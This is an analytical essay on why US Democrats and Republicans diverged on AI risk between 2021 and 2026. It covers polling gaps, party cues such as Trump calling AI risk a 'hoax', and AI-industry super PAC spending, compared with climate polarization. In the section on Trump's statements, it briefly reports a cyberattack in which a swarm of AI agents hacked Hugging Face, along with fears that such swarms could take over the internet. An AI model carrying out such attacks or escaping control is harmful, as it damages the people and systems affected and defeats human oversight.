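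### Do age, education or jobs explain the gaps?

Democrats are younger than Republicans on average, and more of them have degrees and office jobs. If young graduates worried more about AI than other people, regardless of party, some party gap would appear even if everyone ignored politicians.

Age has helped move the party gap toward greater concern among Democrats, but its effect must be small. In 2023, according to McClain and Park, 42% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 50 to 64 were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026 the order had reversed, to 55% and 47%. If Democrats had ten percentage points more under-30s than Republicans and ten points fewer people aged 50 to 64, and people of the same age answered alike in both parties, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited would have been 1.7 points below the Republican share in 2023 and 0.8 points above it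 in 2026. The actual Democratic share in 2023 was 13 points below the Republican share.

Education matters much more for the use of AI. Bloom and Makridis analyzed 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week, and they were also more likely to have a college degree (57% to 30%). In a model that accounts for education, workers with a degree were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than workers who never attended college. The party gap in that model fell to 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero. When the model also accounted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

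Brookings takes the same view of counties. Those with a lot of office and information work are the most exposed to AI, and many are urban, but it treats their politics as a by-product of the work people do there.

People who use AI more aren't necessarily less worried about it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the gap in worry is a by-product too. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern among adults under 30, who stand out both for using AI and for expecting it to harm society.

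So Democrats' heavier use could make them more worried, but the difference in use is too small to matter much. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democratic workers and 25% of Republican workers were frequent users, a gap of about 5 points. If each frequent user were 26 points more likely to worry than each non-user, this would create a party gap in worry of only 1.3 points, and that assumes using AI causes the worry. People who follow AI news closely may be more likely both to try AI and to fear it.

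Bloom and Makridis treat the party gap in fear of losing one's job as the exception to their account, but it is still small and has appeared in only one quarter. Their sample may also exaggerate the gap slightly, because it leaves out many of the people least attached to either party. They counted independents as members of the party each had last named and dropped those who had never named one.

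Fewer studies have applied this kind of test to worry about AI in general, but Clearer Thinking, a research group, did so with data from October 2025. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern, and the whole model explained only 8% of the variation between people. Conservatives were slightly less worried about AI's effects on inequality and discrimination, two subjects on which the parties already disagreed. That was a fair description of opinion in late 2025. It would be worth running the same model on people surveyed in autumn 2026, because a gap of about 20 points ought to show up in the results.

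### How far to trust these numbers

A poll's published margin of error is for the whole sample, and the margin on a party gap is at least twice as large. Each party makes up at most half the sample, which multiplies the margin by about 1.4, and subtracting one party's figure from the other's multiplies it by about 1.4 again. Pew's June 2025 survey had a margin of 1.6 points, so its gap of +1 had a margin of at least 3.2 points and was indistinguishable from zero. The gap of −13 in 2023 was a real difference by any reasonable standard.

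Smaller polls measure party gaps much less precisely. The AI Policy Institute's poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points. If a third of its respondents were independents, the margin on its 12-point party gap was about 10 points, so the true gap could have been anywhere from 2 to 22 points. Comparing that poll with Annenberg's is therefore a poor basis for concluding that one question divides the parties exactly twice as much as the other.

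Question wording can greatly change the level of worry people report. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in 2023, one in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion. Some people evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" very readily. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three causes that were most likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. With only three choices, someone who worries about AI might not choose it.

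This second format could also distort the party gap. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, which leaves them fewer choices for AI. They could therefore look less worried about AI than Republicans even if they were equally worried.

Sponsorship is another reason to read the polls with care. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, so it has an interest in publishing questions on which the parties agree, because it can then show legislators bipartisan support. But Annenberg, a university center, also found that most Republicans wanted the government to do more, so the evidence of a Republican majority for regulation doesn't rest on the institute's poll alone.

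### When the gaps were weak

The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who asked members of each party the same question twice, because a difference between two polls with different wording may be due only to the wording. The extinction row compares liberals with conservatives.

| Question | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change among Democrats or liberals | Change among Republicans or conservatives |
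|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | −13 (2023) | +1 (2025) | +5 | −9 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | −3 (2023) | +17 (2026) | +19 | −1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew) | −16 (2024) | +13 (2026) | +20 | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | −1 (2024) | +12 (2026) | +6 | −7 |

In every row, Democrats and liberals became more worried or distrustful relative to Republicans and conservatives. The gap in fear of losing one's own job also shifted this way, but only by about three points.

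The claim that the parties hardly differ on AI risk has been true for less time than its popularity suggests. Republicans were clearly more worried about AI in general in 2021 and 2023, although the parties hardly differed on extinction risk in 2023. The claim fits 2025 best. Pew found no gap between the parties that June, Clearer Thinking found no overall effect of politics in October, and Gallup found that workers in both parties still feared for their jobs about equally.

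That description stopped being reliable in the first months of 2026. By early March, Democrats were 23 points more likely than Republicans to view AI negatively, and Democrats or liberals were also the more worried side in every later poll on harm or dislike described above. The change may look more sudden than it was, because pollsters had not previously compared the parties on most of these questions. Opinion could have been shifting during 2025 in ways that Pew's three-way question was too coarse to detect. The older description holds up best on regulation. Majorities of both parties still want more of it, though those majorities are no longer the same size.

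These results count against the cross-cutting forecast, at least as a description of voters. It predicted small gaps whose direction would vary from question to question, but by September 2026 the direction had settled and some of the gaps were large. They are still well short of the 54 points that separate the parties on whether global warming has begun. However, liberals and conservatives moved 20 points apart on extinction risk in about three years, which is faster than the climate gap grew. That gap took eleven years to widen by 36 points. Republicans were also the more concerned party on AI between 2021 and 2023, and Gallup's climate series has no comparable period. Since the AI gap has already reversed once in a short time, it could do so again, particularly if it depends on who is president.

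## Signals from party leaders

In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The presidency changed hands in between, so voters may have been taking their views from politicians.

### How cues work

Few people know enough about AI to judge its risks for themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports a late 2024 survey in which people in the United States, Germany and Italy chose among three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Only 24% chose the right one, that chatbots predict patterns, which is worse than random guessing. They did this poorly even though they had a chance of being paid for a correct answer.

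A voter who can't judge an issue can still notice who is on each side of it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) describes climate change as a "hard" issue that became an "easy" one for many people. It seemed to demand expertise at first, but once the parties had taken sides, people could react to it as they reacted to the parties, without learning more about the climate.

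Party leaders can influence voters' views of AI in two ways. A Republican who knows nothing about language models but trusts Donald Trump can adopt Trump's view of them. Another Republican, who has never heard Trump mention AI but dislikes Bernie Sanders, can learn that Sanders is hostile to AI and become more favorable to it in response. Both end up less worried, and researchers can't tell from an ordinary poll whether a respondent followed a leader or reacted against an opponent.

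A party leader's signal can influence voters only if it reaches them and they know which party it came from. Its effect should be weaker when other leaders of the same party contradict it. Voters can also influence leaders, because politicians read polls.

### Whose cues divided the parties on climate

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democrats. They say the party messages Republicans encountered in the news came mainly from Democrats who wanted action. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They then used software to measure possible causes in news coverage and checked which ones rose and fell with skepticism. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders,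 especially Democrats.

This match in timing doesn't prove that the cues came first. Democrats may have talked about climate most when a fight in Congress was already making Republicans doubtful. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They present it as further evidence that the cues caused the skepticism. Mechanical Turk users aren't a cross-section of the country, but an experiment avoids the timing problem.

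A Republican backlash can explain only part of the polarization in Gallup's figures, because most of the change before 2008 was among Democrats, who were presumably following their own leaders. The backlash explanation fits the Republican drop between 2008 and 2010 well, since Barack Obama had just taken office. It fits the drop between 2016 and 2021 less well, because a Republican was president for most of that time.

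Guber gives more weight to what Republican leaders said. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, who had made the igloo joke about Al Gore five years earlier, took a snowball onto the Senate floor as evidence against global warming. Guber cites the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which counted 182 members of that Congress, all Republicans, who denied global warming or questioned whether humans cause it. A few weeks after the snowball, Gallup found that 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime.

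Congress divided before the public did, which suggests that voters and leaders match because voters followed leaders, rather than the other way around. Some leaders changed their positions a great deal. Inhofe had co-sponsored the 1990 amendments that strengthened the Clean Air Act, and Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, had voted for them.

Distrust of scientists does not seem to fully explain why conservatives doubt climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Tesler found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt about climate change, but had no influence on their doubt about evolution. If distrust of scientists were the whole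 explanation, following political news should make little difference to either belief.

The United States was the only country in Tesler's comparison where greater political interest was associated with both more skepticism about human-caused warming among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. Tesler's survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution.

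In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal that described climate change as a threat either to the environment or to national security. They varied whether they attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could be more effective when attributed to Republican or military leaders.

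One finding seems to contradict the idea that Republicans heard mainly calls for action. The Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) summarizes an analysis of 1,768 press releases about climate change, which found that newspapers gave more visibility to messages opposing action. But those releases came from businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups, whereas Merkley and Stecula's argument is about party leaders. Republicans could have read doubts from business and demands for action from Democrats in the same article. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) found that newspapers increasingly featured politicians in their climate coverage and gave scientists less room, so Republicans certainly had more chances to hear politicians as time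 went on.

These studies disagree about which party's leaders mattered more, and that affects what to expect for AI. If voters mainly follow their own party's leaders, a Republican president who dismisses AI risk should make Republicans less worried. If voters mainly react against the other party's leaders, the same president should make Democrats more worried. Either response would widen the gap between the parties.

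### AI cues before September 2026

Until 2025, American voters had few party cues about AI to follow. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* also examined party platforms and leaders' Facebook posts in the same three countries, and AI and automation were not prominent in either. Still, when the researchers contacted 2,991 of their respondents again around the end of 2024, about a quarter had tried to find out where a political leader stood on the subject.

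On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Republicans who noticed these orders could infer that their president saw AI as a race to win and safety rules as an obstacle. That July, the Senate sent a different signal by voting 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

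The polls don't show which kind of cue mattered more. Republicans became less concerned about AI in general between 2023 and 2025, as we would expect if they were following Trump. But YouGov found that conservatives' worry about AI causing human extinction hardly changed, while liberals became much more worried. Liberals may have been reacting against Trump, listening to Democratic leaders or responding to the technology itself. Probably few voters had heard of an executive order about AI, so orders alone are a weak explanation for either change.

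### Trump's statements and the Republican response

The cues became much more prominent in September 2026. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei pointed to AI's growing ability to build its own successors and to a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that weekend that AI development should be paced.

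Trump's first reply, during a visit to Ireland on the Sunday, was fairly mild. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

On Monday Trump was much blunter, writing on social media that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump named Amodei and compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

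The following Saturday, September 19, Trump listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). In the same post he promised an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force.

Together, these posts gave Republicans both kinds of cue. Their own leader told them that the risks were fake and that the people raising the alarm were Democrats. On the Monday he had made the comparison with climate change himself, suggesting that the people who wanted guardrails on AI had also warned about the climate, which he called a hoax too. Republicans who already dismissed climate warnings could apply that opinion to AI instead of forming a new one, which is how the parties would divide under the absorption forecast.

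Trump faced a difficulty because the best-known people raising the alarm about AI, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, run AI companies and aren't Democratic politicians. Musk, who had also called for more government oversight, spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024. In the climate debate, by contrast, a prominent person raising the alarm was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president. Anthropic is the easiest of the AI companies to present as an opponent, because the Pentagon has tried to label it a security risk and the government temporarily banned one of its models. But that dispute is with one company, which many voters may not associate with either party.

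Republicans could also dismiss the warnings without mentioning Democrats. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded rules that would bankrupt them, implying that they had another motive. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans in Congress who saw the warnings as a money grab. These Republicans trusted the technology but deeply distrusted the largest companies making it.

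Other Republicans openly disagreed with the president. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Senator Josh Hawley argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. He had already introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal program for evaluating advanced systems.

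A dozen or so lawmakers are only about one in twenty Republicans in Congress, and they are the ones who chose to talk to a reporter. Tillis, who was not running for re-election, had little to lose. Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. A Republican can agree with that and still worry about cyberattacks or jobs.

Even so, this is quite different from the climate case. By 2002, Guber writes, consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters, so the party already had a position. In September 2026, MS NOW found Republicans struggling to say what their position on AI should be, though most of those it spoke to thought it shouldn't be Trump's.

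Governor Greg Abbott of Texas broke with Trump on data centers, saying that the companies building them had dug their own grave. His complaint weakens Trump's claim that Democrats invented the opposition, though it doesn't show that Abbott shares the fear of AI itself. A New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters also weakens the claim, because 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centers to power AI. Trump was wrong about these voters, but his claim could become more accurate if Republicans believe it and drop their opposition.

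### Did the statements widen the gap?

If Trump's posts changed opinion, the party gap should be wider after September 14 than before it. A fair test would use the same question, worded identically, before and after that date. A YouGov poll for The Economist, conducted from September 18 to 21, found the 24-point gap on whether the risks of AI are "very serious". The comparison lacks a party breakdown of that question from shortly before the posts, so it has to rely on polls with different wording.

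| Interviews (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27–March 3 | Negative view of AI (The Greek Courier) | 56% | 33% | +23 |
| June 10–11 | Support government review of models before release (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| September 15–16 | Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI* (2026)) | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| September 18–21 | Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | +24 |

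The first and last rows come closest to a before-and-after comparison of attitudes to AI. They suggest that a gap of more than 20 points existed six months before Trump called the risks a hoax. They can't rule out an effect from the posts, because the two questions measure different things. In August, the gap on "very serious" might have been 15 points, or already 24.

The middle two rows cover policy and priorities rather than opinions about AI risk. The apparently smaller gap after the posts is no evidence that Trump brought the parties together. Each poll interviewed 1,007 likely voters, so each party gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. "Safety" is also easy to favor when the question includes no tradeoffs.

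*Trump and AI* is more useful for what it found about the president himself, one or two days after his Monday posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the others were unsure (42%) rather than disapproving (18%), and 69% of Republicans who had an opinion approved. Fewer Democrats were undecided, with 86% disapproving and only 10% unsure.

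Many Republicans also didn't know Trump's position on AI. Asked whether he gave priority to innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. A loyal Republican who thinks Trump puts safety first has no reason to stop caring about it. But at least 15% of Republicans understood his position and rejected it, since 73% put safety first themselves and 42% thought Trump put innovation first.

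In the middle of September Republican opinion still didn't match the president's. This could mean that his cue had failed, or that two days was too short for it to take effect. Strong partisans took a few months to divide over global warming in 1997. In October 2026 Ortutay and Sanders reported worry in both parties, which is evidence against a sudden Republican turn, though people can share a worry and still differ widely in how strongly they feel it.

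Even with perfectly matched wording, a poll taken after Trump dismissed the danger of AI would also measure the effect of other events. Amodei, Altman and Musk were warning about AI in the same days, and the summer's hacks were still in the news.

Suppose that before September 12, 40% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought the risks very serious. The industry's warnings then add 6 points in each party, while Trump's posts add 4 points among Democrats and subtract 5 among Republicans. The next poll finds 50% and 31%, so the party gap has grown from 10 points to 19. In this example, the 9-point increase is due entirely to Trump's posts, because the warnings moved both parties equally. Anyone who looked only at Republicans would conclude that the posts had no effect, because the Republican figure rose by just 1 point.

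But suppose that nobody paid attention to Trump, and that the warnings added 10 points among Democrats and 1 among Republicans, perhaps because Republicans trust those executives less. The poll would find the same 50% and 31%, so the two surveys could not distinguish between these explanations. A pollster could do better by asking respondents what they had heard. If party cues are influencing opinion, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, as Tesler found for climate change.

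Trump blamed Democrats by name on September 19, the second day of YouGov's interviewing, so some respondents answered before he had done so. The poll is therefore better evidence for the effect of "hoax" than of "Democratic hoax", and it can't show how long either effect would last.

### What happens when a political message has no party label

An experiment can avoid the problem of simultaneous events because it assigns messages to people at random. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Giacomo Battiston and four co-authors, reports one with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The interviews took place between October 10 and November 4, 2024, just before the American election.

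Respondents read either nothing or one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. The pessimistic speech warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a Change.org petition.

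The pessimistic speech raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In the American results, the pessimistic speech raised it by 6.3 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 5.7.

The drop in willingness to take political action came from the optimistic and balanced speeches, each of which made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on signing, so the finding gives politicians little reason to avoid warning about AI. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by nearly 7 points. Battiston and his co-authors tested many subgroups, so that result could be due to chance, but older people vote in large numbers, and a campaign might want to check whether it holds up.

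The researchers also report that the speeches reduced polarization, which they measured as four times the product of the shares supporting the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. This index is 1 if people divide evenly between the two petitions and 0 if one petition has no supporters. The balanced speech lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic speech by 0.037, but the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013. The pessimistic speech had more effect on respondents who had started out hopeful about AI, and the optimistic speech had more effect on those who had started out gloomy, so views tended to converge.

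This index does not measure the gap between the parties. If the parties were the same size, the index would be 1 whether every Democrat signed the pessimistic petition and every Republican the optimistic one, or half of each party signed each petition. In the second case, the party gap would be zero.

None of the speeches carried a party label. They open with "Ladies and Gentlemen, Fellow Citizens" and never name a party or a real politician, so respondents could react to what the speaker said but not to the speaker's party. Some might have guessed a party from a phrase such as "tech tycoons", but the researchers found no significant differences in the effects by political ideology, which suggests that few did. The experiment therefore tested arguments about AI rather than elite cues. It shows that people on the left and right can respond similarly to the same message about AI when they don't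 know whose message it is.

That is good evidence that AI didn't already divide people by party in 2024. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when Trump calls the risks a hoax, because everyone knows which party he leads. To test that, researchers would need to show the same statement to three groups, attributing it to Trump for one, to a leading Democrat for another and to nobody for the third. If people responded only to the argument, the attribution would make no difference to their answers.

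The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. But each respondent had read only one speech, by a fictional politician, while a president can repeat a message every week. Trump called AI fears a hoax at least twice in six days.

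## Industry money and local costs

If a party gap on AI rested only on Trump's statements, it might fade after he leaves office in January 2029. But an industry that fears regulation can fund its side of an argument for decades, as fossil-fuel companies did on climate change.

### How an industry can divide the parties

Climate policy requires coal, oil and gas companies to sell less of their products. Each company stands to lose a lot, so it has a strong reason to fight, while a cooler planet benefits everyone a little. That explains why climate policy met opposition, but not why the parties split over it.

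One reason the parties split over climate is that fossil-fuel jobs are concentrated in Republican areas, and this link can strengthen over time. West Virginia, a coal state, voted for Bill Clinton twice and has voted Republican in every presidential election since.

Oil and gas donations also shifted toward Republicans, who received roughly six in ten dollars in 1990 and nearly nine in ten by 2012, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. In *Oil and Gas Companies Invest in Legislators That Vote Against the Environment*, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2020) used 28 years of donation records to test whether the money changed votes or followed them. They found that the more often members of Congress voted against environmental measures, the more the industry gave them afterwards. The one-sided giving was therefore partly a result of the party split, though it probably also helped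 to keep the split going.

Companies also paid for doubt about the science. For *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organizations opposed to mainstream climate science or policy. He used software to identify topics from words that tend to occur together, then compared organizations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations with those that had not. The funded organizations were more likely to have written texts meant to polarize the issue, and they emphasized different topics, such as the benefits of carbon dioxide.

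Farrell's comparison can't prove that the money changed what the organizations wrote, because donors may have chosen organizations that were already the most combative. It also doesn't measure how many people read the texts or believed them. Industry-funded doubt is a poor explanation for the first phase of the climate split, because Democrats' views shifted most before 2008 and the texts were hardly aimed at them. It fits the later Republican decline better.

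### What AI companies stand to lose

The cost of regulation to an AI company depends on the rule. A company can test a model before release, or tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and still sell the product. A pause in development would cost far more, as would the ban on superintelligence that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed in 2026. Most of the laws in dispute so far are the cheaper kind. If pauses and bans became mainstream policy, the industry would have more reason to fight as oil companies did.

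Some AI rules might help the companies that ask for them. Anthropic supports stricter regulation. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker of technology companies' political spending, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of seeking policies that would benefit its own business. Coal companies rarely faced a similar suspicion over carbon caps.

The AI industry's geography is also quite different. Its best-known companies are based in and around San Francisco, one of the most Democratic parts of the country. Data centers are more scattered and often rural, but they employ few people once they are built. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told Newsweek that focus group participants called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

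A coal mine may pollute a town, but it also pays many of the town's wages, so its neighbors have a reason to defend it. A data center's neighbors have much less reason to defend it. If anything, data centers could turn rural Republicans against the AI industry.

### Where the AI money went in 2026

AI companies and investors became large political donors in the 2026 election. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and compares them to "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma". But the money came from two opposed camps, and each supported candidates in both parties.

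Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First supports stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it another $25 million between them.

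Anthropic's role in the Public First network is hard to determine. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the company announced $20 million for the network's parent nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others funded opposition to regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from using its donations on elections. Yet the nonprofit is the largest donor to the network's super PACs, and it does not have to name its other backers, so voters can't find out whose money paid for many of the ads.

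Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network spent $37.6 million in 50 races. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a party primary. Republicans therefore accounted for 64% of the spending in support of candidates, or 56% without the $5.2 million spent on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

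Public First seems to lean the other way, but one race, Bores's, accounts for most of its Democratic money. By December 1, 2026, its Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and its Republican arm had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Estimates of what Public First spent to support Bores range from about $13 million to $15 million. If the Democratic arm paid for all of it, that arm spent at most about $5.4 million on other races, less than the Republican arm spent.

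The table gives spending and results for the Bores primary and four competitive general elections, as reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Race | Network and position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Alex Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
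| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,426 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,485 | Ricketts won |

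In the Florida race, the industry-backed network supported the Democrat, and the network that wants stricter rules supported the Republican. In recent climate politics, it would have been hard to imagine an oil company backing a Democrat while environmentalists spent money to elect the Republican.

The election results are a poor guide to what voters think of AI regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races lost. Democrats had a good year, so party probably mattered more than AI. Even the New York primary was no clear victory for the industry, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive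 races called, but that count combines the two industries.

Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, who would win anyway. Such spending makes sense for a donor who wants friends in both parties, but hardly for one who wants a particular party to control Congress.

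Elon Musk, who owns an AI business, is the big exception. He was by far the largest donor in the midterms, giving more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million. It seems more accurate to treat Musk as a Republican donor than as a representative of the AI industry, because he also has interests in cars, rockets and social media, and has called for more government oversight of AI. Counting his donations as AI money, and assuming that nearly all of them helped Republicans, would make the industry look even more one-sided than oil.

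Apart from Musk's, the industry's money supports factions in both parties, as the cross-cutting forecast predicts. The Republican share of Leading the Future's supportive spending is close to the Republican share of oil donations in 1990, although the first figure covers independent ads and the second covers contributions to candidates and parties. If Democrats in Congress begin to vote consistently for stricter rules, AI donors may shift toward Republicans, as oil donors did.

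Voters may also associate the AI industry with one party, even though its political spending is divided. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaign ads, mainly from Democrats, attacked technology companies or politicians close to them. It found only two ads that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running such ads, so its claim that the message wins elections deserves some doubt. The count is more useful because it suggests that many voters heard that Republicans and AI companies were allies, while few probably heard that the same companies paid for ads supporting Democrats.

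In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made the money part of her attack. She called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. A donation can therefore work as an elite cue, showing voters which side the industry is on, even if the candidate who receives it loses.

### An industry that warns about its own product

Amodei and other AI executives warn publicly about their own product, whereas oil companies did not campaign on the dangers of oil. This makes the strategy Farrell studied harder to copy, because an organization that wanted to cast doubt on the risks of AI would have to explain why the companies themselves keep bringing them up.

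The clearest attempt to sway opinion on the industry's behalf comes from Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. It campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors. Arguing that a rule would do more harm than good is different from denying the danger, though one can lead to the other. Curi reports that the networks' election ads largely avoided the subject of AI, so they did even less to spread doubt about the danger.

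Repeating Farrell's study for AI would be difficult. He could compare funded and unfunded organizations because he knew which had taken money from Exxon or the Kochs. Undisclosed donations would make that comparison less reliable, and a researcher would also have to distinguish donations by companies that want weaker rules from donations by companies that want stricter ones.

Warnings from insiders probably increase worry in both parties. In its write-up of the May 2026 Axios Harris poll on company reputations, Axios names executives' predictions of job losses as one source of public unease about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made the same point in the Newsweek discussion. But people may also doubt the executives' motives, as did the Republicans who called the September warnings a money grab.

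### Do people sort by company or by technology?

In the same Axios Harris poll, people rated 100 of the most visible brands in the United States. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened, but Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, so the difference between their gaps suggests that people react to who runs a company and how it gets on with the president, as well as to the technology. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

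That dispute could also have hidden a partisan gap caused by views of AI itself. Suppose Republicans rate any AI company 12 points higher than Democrats do because they view AI more warmly. If the dispute then lowers Anthropic's rating by 6 points among Republicans and raises it by 5 among Democrats, the gap shrinks to 1 point. Anthropic's high overall rank, 15th against OpenAI's 68th, makes a large loss among Republicans less likely but doesn't rule out this explanation.

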